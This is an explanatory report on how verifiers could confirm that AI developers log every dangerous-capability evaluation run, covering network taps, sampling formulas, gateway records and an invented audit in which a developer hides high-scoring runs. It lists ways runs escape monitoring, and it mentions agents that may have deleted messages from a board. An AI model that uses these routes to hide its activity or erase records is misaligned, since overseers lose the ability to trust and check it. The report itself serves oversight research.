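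Ten million tokens is little for a large developer. OpenAI at first let the investigators process 40 million tokens per minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on their second visit and 400 million on their third. At the highest rate, the ten runs would use 1.5 seconds of the three investigators' allowance, though they would take longer in practice because the model has to wait for replies from the simulated server. Over a day, that allowance is 576 billion tokens. A meter with an error of only 0.1% could be wrong by 576 million tokens, enough to hide 57 evaluations of this size.

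Real totals are much less precise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might therefore declare a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference would be enough for 2.5 million evaluations of ten million tokens each.

These methods were designed for projects much larger than a single evaluation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its survey of verification methods to projects that use thousands of chips for months. At that scale, an error of a few per cent may not matter, but to find one evaluation, a verifier needs a record of each piece of work the chips did.

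### What a chip's electric current reveals

Sensors outside a chip can show what kind of work the chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to one NVIDIA H200 and recorded it for 23.4 hours. A detector trained only on permitted work (answering requests and idling) raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of model training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

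An evaluation run would probably not set off this alarm, because the chip does the same kind of work for test questions as for customers' requests. The method might help with a machine that the developer declares idle, because the verifier can ask about any activity that the current shows. Idling is easy to tell apart from generating text. A detector that Kimpson trained only on a chip generating text was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip idled.

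The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights. The verifier also has to record the permitted work on the operator's own hardware, so the operator has a chance to interfere. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training, without any sign that something was wrong.

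### Recording the network traffic

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes capturing the work itself. He has agreements between rival states in mind and doubts that totals of computation would be enough to enforce them. His design relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable:

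1. The developer divides its machines into groups. A group that only answers requests can be as small as a few hundred chips, while one that trains models may have to cover a whole cluster. Each group can communicate with the outside only through a cable with a tap.
2. The tap hashes everything that passes through, including requests, answers and files, without interpreting any of it. It sends the hashes to both the verifier and the developer.
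3. The developer stores the data behind the hashes, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and lists what each stretch of hashes contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer has to feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own building.
5. Computers that each side trusts check the data against the hashes, repeat the model's computation and compare their conclusions. They release only a short verdict.

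The developer fails the check if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If the repeated computation doesn't match the recorded result, the two sides investigate.

The tap hashes the traffic, so the developer can't choose which work is recorded. If the engineer sends the hacking tasks to a model inside a tapped group, the verifier holds hashes of her requests and the model's answers whether or not she logs the run. If she left the run out of the log and one of her requests is sampled, the verifier will look for the run there and find no entry.

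The developer must not have any other way to get data in or out. Cankaya assumes guards, cameras, inspections and measures against hidden signals in radio waves or power lines. He thinks such signals can realistically be kept below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminated. Smuggling out a model's weights at that rate would be very slow, but a score between 0 and 20 fits in five bits and could still get out. The tasks would still have to get in, and if they came through the cable, the verifier would hold their hashes.

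### How many samples to check

If a fraction f of the captured work is hidden from the log and the verifier checks k random samples, the chance of finding at least one hidden piece is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 1% hidden and 300 samples, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table shows other combinations.

| Share hidden | 100 samples | 300 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
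| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of requests, so 300 random samples are as effective for a billion requests as for a million.

The formula holds only if someone other than the developer recorded the work that the verifier samples. If the verifier draws 300 samples from the developer's log, none of them can be an unlogged run. For that population, f and P are both zero, however many runs the developer left out.

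The verifier also has to choose the samples after the developer has committed to the data, and recognise a hidden run when a sample contains one. If she recognises only half of these runs, f is effectively halved and the 95% chance of detection drops to 78%.

A single run is much less than 1% of the work. Cankaya uses an example of 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If the engineer's run takes 1,000 requests, f is about one in 17 million, and 300 samples have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of including any of the run's requests. To reach 95%, the verifier would need about 51 million samples. If the developer had to prove each one in zero knowledge, at zkLLM's 803 seconds per proof, the work would occupy about 470,000 chips for a day, more than twice the number in the example.

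Random checks are better at finding a large hidden testing programme than a single small run. If the developer does all its testing on one cluster that handles ten million requests a day, the verifier can sample only that cluster. The run then makes up one in 10,000 requests, and about 30,000 samples are enough. Software in the isolated computers could also search all the captured requests for the text of the 20 tasks, which takes far less computing than repeating the model's work. A developer could get around this by rewording or encoding the tasks. Cankaya suggests that AI systems could read the captured data and judge what it was for, but warns that text in the data could manipulate them.

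### Cost and confidentiality

Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. For his example of 200,000 chips, he calculates that 100 extra chips could produce enough zero-knowledge proofs each day to establish, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. He estimates that each proof would cost ten times as much for a model 100 times larger. The cost of the taps is less certain because it depends on how much other traffic passes through the cables, which he lists as an open question. Some components don't exist yet, and nobody has tested the complete system. The paper is a draft that Cankaya published to invite criticism.

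The design does much to protect the developer's secrets. The verifier receives only hashes, and the developer can recompute them from its own copy to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The verifier's equipment could still leak one bit with each deliberate error, so the two sides would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate.

Protecting customers' privacy may be harder. The developer must be able to produce the captured data for as long as the verifier may ask for it, and most of it would be private conversations. A company that promises to delete them after 30 days couldn't keep that promise and still pass a check in the third month. Separate hardware for evaluation would avoid much of this problem, because the verifier could limit the full capture to that hardware and use a current probe elsewhere.

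Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, so they limit it to very large uses of computing. Shavit also excludes small-scale work, because monitoring it would mean watching people's personal computers. Searching for single evaluation runs would require detailed monitoring at the small scale that both proposals avoid, so it would be easier to justify as a condition that a developer accepts for its own test machines than as a general rule.

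### Machines that nobody monitors

Taps cover only the machines that have them. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared work in known data centres and hidden data centres as separate problems. To find hidden centres, they rely on personnel and intelligence agencies as well as chip tracking. The engineer needs only one server, while a hidden centre with thousands of chips needs a building, a large power supply and many workers.

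Shavit acknowledges that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs his scheme can detect. When he wrote in 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs. He also notes that people can copy a finished model without detection and run it on consumer graphics cards. An evaluation needs only a finished model, so that minimum is far larger than any evaluation.

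A verifier can make hidden runs less convenient by requiring the developer to list every site and contractor that receives a readable copy of the weights. Beyond that, the verifier depends on people to report hidden runs. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the quickest measures to introduce.

### Bills and gateway records

Some independent counts already exist. A developer that rents its chips doesn't control the provider's records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula with which a cloud provider can estimate a customer's computation:

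operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Eight H100s at 30% utilisation for one hour would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The provider can calculate this without seeing the customer's model or data.

Suppose a developer rents eight chips only for the hacking tests. The provider's records show that the chips were active for 300 hours in March, but the log accounts for 290. The verifier asks about the other ten. The explanation may be harmless, such as loading the model or testing the software, but the developer has to give one, and the verifier can check it against the times in the provider's records. Ten hours would go unnoticed in the total for a cluster that also trains models. The activity data is more informative than a bill, since customers generally pay for rented chips whether or not they use them.

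Many requests to a company's models pass through a gateway, software that checks who sent them, enforces limits and counts tokens. OpenAI almost certainly needed a count like this to set a limit for METR. The verifier can ask for the gateway's count for a single checkpoint. Suppose the log shows 200 runs and 212 million tokens on Thursday's checkpoint, but the gateway counted 223 million tokens. The missing 11 million tokens are enough for about 10 average runs. That gap would be too small to notice in the company's total for the day, but it stands out on an unreleased checkpoint, which has few other users. If the gateway also stores a hash of each request, the verifier can look for requests that match known tasks but no log entry.

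The developer owns the gateway and could edit its records. The developer could make this harder by sending a hash of the records to an outside log every hour, before anyone knows which hours the verifier will ask about. Even without the hashes, the records would expose a run that an engineer forgot to log. The message board at OpenAI is an example of how much a second record inside the same company can reveal.

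A run on a private copy of the weights never passes through the gateway, but the engineer has to download that copy, and the developer can record every checkpoint download. If the storage records show that she copied Thursday's checkpoint to her own machine on Friday morning, and the log contains no run from that machine, the verifier can ask her what she did with the copy.

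## One evaluation campaign checked from start to finish, and who could require it

No single check detects every way to omit a run, so a verifier has to combine several. The following invented campaign uses the same test as before, with 20 hacking tasks and a limit of eight successes on average.

### The plan and the reported result

On 3 April, a developer files a plan for 200 numbered runs on one checkpoint, with seeds that depend on a future public random number. The plan includes these rules:

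- A crashed run gets one retry with the same seed. Both attempts stay in the log, and a slot that crashes twice scores 20.
- A run without a closing entry after 24 hours also scores 20, unless records outside the developer's control show that its machine stopped.
- An engineer can label a run as a pilot only in its opening entry.

The developer also signs a statement that its log contains every run of these tasks on this checkpoint between 1 and 30 April, including pilots. In May it reports 200 scored results averaging 7.8, which is a pass. The log has 230 opening entries and 214 closing entries.

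### Checks before reading the results

The verifier starts with the public register, which lists one log for the developer and one plan for this test. If it listed a second plan, she could ask the developer to open it. Next, she confirms that the plan matches its hash and that its timestamp is earlier than the random number.

Next she compares two log heads that witnesses have countersigned. The log had 5,000 entries at the start of April and 5,460 at the end, and the consistency proof between the two heads is valid. She downloads the 460 new entries and recomputes the root. The campaign accounts for 444 of them (230 + 214). The other 16 are labeled as belonging to eight chemistry runs, which she has no right to read. An auditor whom both sides trust opens all 16 and finds only chemistry questions. If the developer had refused to allow this, she could have reported that up to eight hacking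 runs might be hidden there.

### The 30 extra openings

| Runs in the log | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed with a score | 200 |
| Closed as crashed | 8 |
| Closed as pilots | 6 |
| Never closed | 16 |
| Total opened | 230 |

The number of scores equals the number of slots, so comparing only the totals would reveal nothing wrong. When the verifier matches each score to its slot, she finds 198 slots with one score, slot 61 with two and slot 137 with none.

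Slot 137 crashed twice, so it scores 20. In slot 61 the model solved 11 tasks, then someone reran the slot and it solved 5. The plan allows a retry only after a crash, so only the first result counts. She can ask who ordered the second run and whether that person had seen the first score.

The six pilot runs are correctly labeled in their opening entries and need no explanation. The other six runs closed as crashes each have a partial transcript that ends in a software error, followed by one retry, as the plan allows.

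Of the 16 runs that never closed, 12 started within half an hour of each other on 9 April. The developer blames a power failure. The cloud provider's records show that the chips stopped that afternoon, so she accepts the retries.

The other four started on different days and probably finished. The provider's records show that their chips kept working for as long as a normal run takes, and the developer's gateway counted about a million tokens for each, as many as for a completed run. The verifier can ask for their transcripts, the test program's error messages, and the names of everyone who could see a score before the closing entry. She can also ask to interview those people.

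### Four runs decide the verdict

Suppose the developer can't find the four transcripts. The reported average of 7.8 corresponds to 1,560 successes in 200 results. The verifier corrects it as follows:

1. Removing the second result in slot 61 leaves 1,555.
2. Adding 20 for slot 137 gives 1,575, an average of 7.88. The model still passes.
3. The retries of the four unexplained runs had 24 successes in total. Replacing these with 20 for each slot gives 1,631, an average of 8.16. The model breaches the limit.

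The developer may object that a score of 20 is unfair. To bring the model's average up to eight, the four lost runs would have needed 49 successes in total, or more than 12 each on average. That would be very unlikely if the runs were lost at random, but it is quite plausible if someone dropped them because their scores were high. A model that solves 40% of its tasks reaches 13 or more successes in about 2% of runs, or about four runs in 200.

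The developer could also point out that the retries used the same seeds and scored low. This is some evidence in its favour, but slot 61 went from 11 to 5 with the same seed. A developer that thinks the rule is too harsh can file a new plan and repeat the campaign, as long as the first one stays in the register.

### Tokens that no run explains

The gateway counted 218 million tokens for this checkpoint in April. The closing entries account for 204 million and the 16 unclosed runs for nine million, which leaves five million unexplained, enough for about five runs. The gateway also stored a hash of each request, and some of the hashes match the hacking tasks. The matching requests came from the computer of an engineer who writes prompts, and they date from 2 April, the day before the developer filed its plan.

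She may have been tuning the prompt, which is legitimate work. The runs don't change the average of the 200 slots, but they fall within the signed scope and are missing from the log. The developer's claim that its log is complete is therefore false. The verifier can ask for the transcripts and whether anyone used the scores to choose the limit.

She then compares the list of checkpoint downloads with the machines in the log. One copy went to a contractor that has no log entries, so she asks for its records too. If the engineer had copied the weights to a machine that neither the gateway nor the download list covers, none of these checks would have found the engineer's runs.

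### Six omissions

The campaign involved only some of the ways a run can go missing or appear in a misleading form. The table covers six.

| Omission | What catches it | Whom the verifier must trust | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logged run deleted | A consistency proof between countersigned log heads | Enough of the witnesses | A run deleted before its entry reached a published head |
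| The end of the log dropped | The latest log head, with its entry count, held outside the company | Whoever holds that head | Entries made after it |
| A second log kept | A register that names one log per developer, and an acceptance rule | The keeper of the register, and buyers who enforce the rule | A private log that the developer never shows anyone |
| A run made outside the logging test code | Reconciliation with gateway, cloud or network records | Whoever keeps those records | A run on an unmonitored copy of the weights |
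| A run relabelled as debugging | A label fixed in the opening entry, and an auditor who opens every entry | The auditor and the witnesses | A rehearsal that the developer labels as a pilot from the start |
| A transcript false when written | An enclave that runs the model and the tasks and signs the transcript | The chip maker, and whoever has inspected the software | Physical attacks on the chip, and runs outside the enclave |

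Hiding a run takes the least skill when the run is made outside the test code that does the logging. Finding such a run also depends most on records that belong to the developer or its suppliers, so a verifier with a small budget should obtain the gateway and download records before paying for enclaves.

### The records that each audit level would include

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, which differ in which of these records the auditor would see. The costs are loose estimates, and for the higher levels' dates they assumed substantial investment soon after January 2026.

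| Level | Length and cost | Relevant records | What the auditor could detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Company statements and access to several model versions | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but no intentional concealment | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of testing logs, and records of how the company allocates computing | Cherry-picked results | Early to mid-2026 |
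| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic provenance, meaning that the auditor can verify where they came from | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logging across the infrastructure | Selective disclosure, and even fairly small hidden training runs and uses of a finished model | Possibly late 2027 |

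At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. This can reveal cherry-picking without any cryptography, because a result picked from many attempts usually looks worse when someone else repeats the test. In the invented campaign, a level 2 auditor would probably find the two scores in slot 61 if the sample included that slot. According to the paper, auditors at this level would miss problems in areas they didn't sample, as well as long-running concealment.

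The example conclusion for level 3 is that compute accounting shows no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An evaluation is far below any such size, so a level 3 audit could be sound and still miss the engineer's five runs. Only the description of level 4 mentions small hidden uses of a finished model, and expecting to catch a few evaluation runs seems optimistic even there. Level 4 also includes unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams, and bounties for whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing. These measures may be more likely than the logs to reveal a small run.

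### Who could make the record a condition

Government buyers and insurers could require such a record without a new law by refusing safety claims made without one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with stricter ones for areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, since an insurer that must cover them has a reason to ask for evidence. To check that the record is complete, a buyer would have to request the log, the signed statement of scope and access to the gateway records, because a rule about submitted results doesn't cover runs the developer leaves out.

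New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to record and keep the specific tests and results used in an assessment, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, so the June wording is not a guide to current law. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for the EU's AI Office.

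Neither wording requires evidence that no run is missing. The New York bill covered tests *used* in an assessment, so a developer that discards a bad run could argue that the run was never used. A developer can also accurately give the description sought by the EU code without listing every run. A duty to log every run would need a stated scope and a deadline for each entry, or a regulator would struggle to prove a breach.

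The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. NPR's summary of the pledges mentions no duty to keep test records. The article also says that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

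### What evaluators have asked for

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026) has more than 100 signatories. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems. The letter calls for evaluators independent of the company, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and access, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

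None of the five conditions mentions a log of runs or evidence that a record is complete. The condition on access comes closest, because an evaluator who can see what a senior employee sees could compare the log with the gateway and download records herself. She could find the five unlogged runs in the invented campaign this way, but she could not show that nobody had edited the gateway records beforehand.

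The evaluators' demands concern more basic problems than missing runs, such as too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. In four days, an evaluator can barely run her own tests, let alone trace the developer's. A log that she could check with software would help, because matching 444 entries to 200 slots takes seconds, and she could spend her time on the exceptions.

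GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluation log would also miss problems from earlier in development if it covered only the released checkpoint.

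### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records. This access is substantial, but a sample from OpenAI's own files can't include transcripts that were never saved there. To measure how many are missing, METR would need a second source, like the agents' message board it had in July.

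*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's part as a four-month pilot with a team of six. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

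The publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report that.

The right to report such gaps matters for completeness. A verifier with this right could write that four runs have no closing entry and that the developer did not explain why. Readers could then draw their own conclusions, even without seeing a transcript.

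The limits on talking to staff are a bigger problem, because an employee may be the only source of information about a run that left no trace. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report a hidden run would therefore expose herself to her employer. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

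In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and critics judge the programme against that promise. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called the new terms a quiet retreat from it. He has a personal stake in the dispute, but the limits he objects to match those that Apollo published.

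### Whether contracts, staff access and penalties are enough

A sceptic could argue that developers don't need this cryptography. Financial auditors have long checked company accounts through access, interviews and the threat of prosecution, without Merkle trees. METR found the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts by random sampling in its July investigation. In the invented campaign, too, the most important discoveries came from a cloud provider's records, a token count and questions to staff. A contract could require the developer to keep every transcript for five years and let auditors interview anyone, with a large fine for a false statement. A state can also sue, as California did in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents at OpenAI, and courts can order a company to produce its records.

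A verifier who had to choose between a perfect log and free access to staff and internal records should choose the access, because only the access can reveal an unlogged run.

But access depends on the developer's continuing consent, as OpenAI's terms show. The evaluators also negotiate from a weak position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. A log head that witnesses have already countersigned stays valid even if the developer later narrows access or ends the contract.

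Contracts and fines also depend on proof. A developer that promised to keep every transcript can say that a missing run never took place, and without an opening entry the auditor may be unable to show otherwise. The July investigators faced a milder form of this problem when they couldn't rule out that agents had deleted messages from the board. If an outside party had received a hash of the board every hour, the investigators could have checked whether any message present when a hash was taken had later been deleted.

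A fine deters a developer from hiding a bad run only if the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds the gain. Suppose hiding the run lets the developer release its model earlier and earn an extra $5 million, and the fine is $20 million. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $1 million, so hiding the run is profitable. At 30%, the expected fine is $6 million, which is more than the gain. At 5%, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the developer, and a court may be reluctant to impose that for one missing test, especially if the cause was carelessness. The alternative is to raise the chance of discovery by having outsiders hold records.

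Writing the log entries and publishing the hashes costs very little next to a $1 million audit, so cost is a weak objection to requiring the log. Enclaves and network taps are harder to justify because they are expensive or untested at the scale of a large developer.
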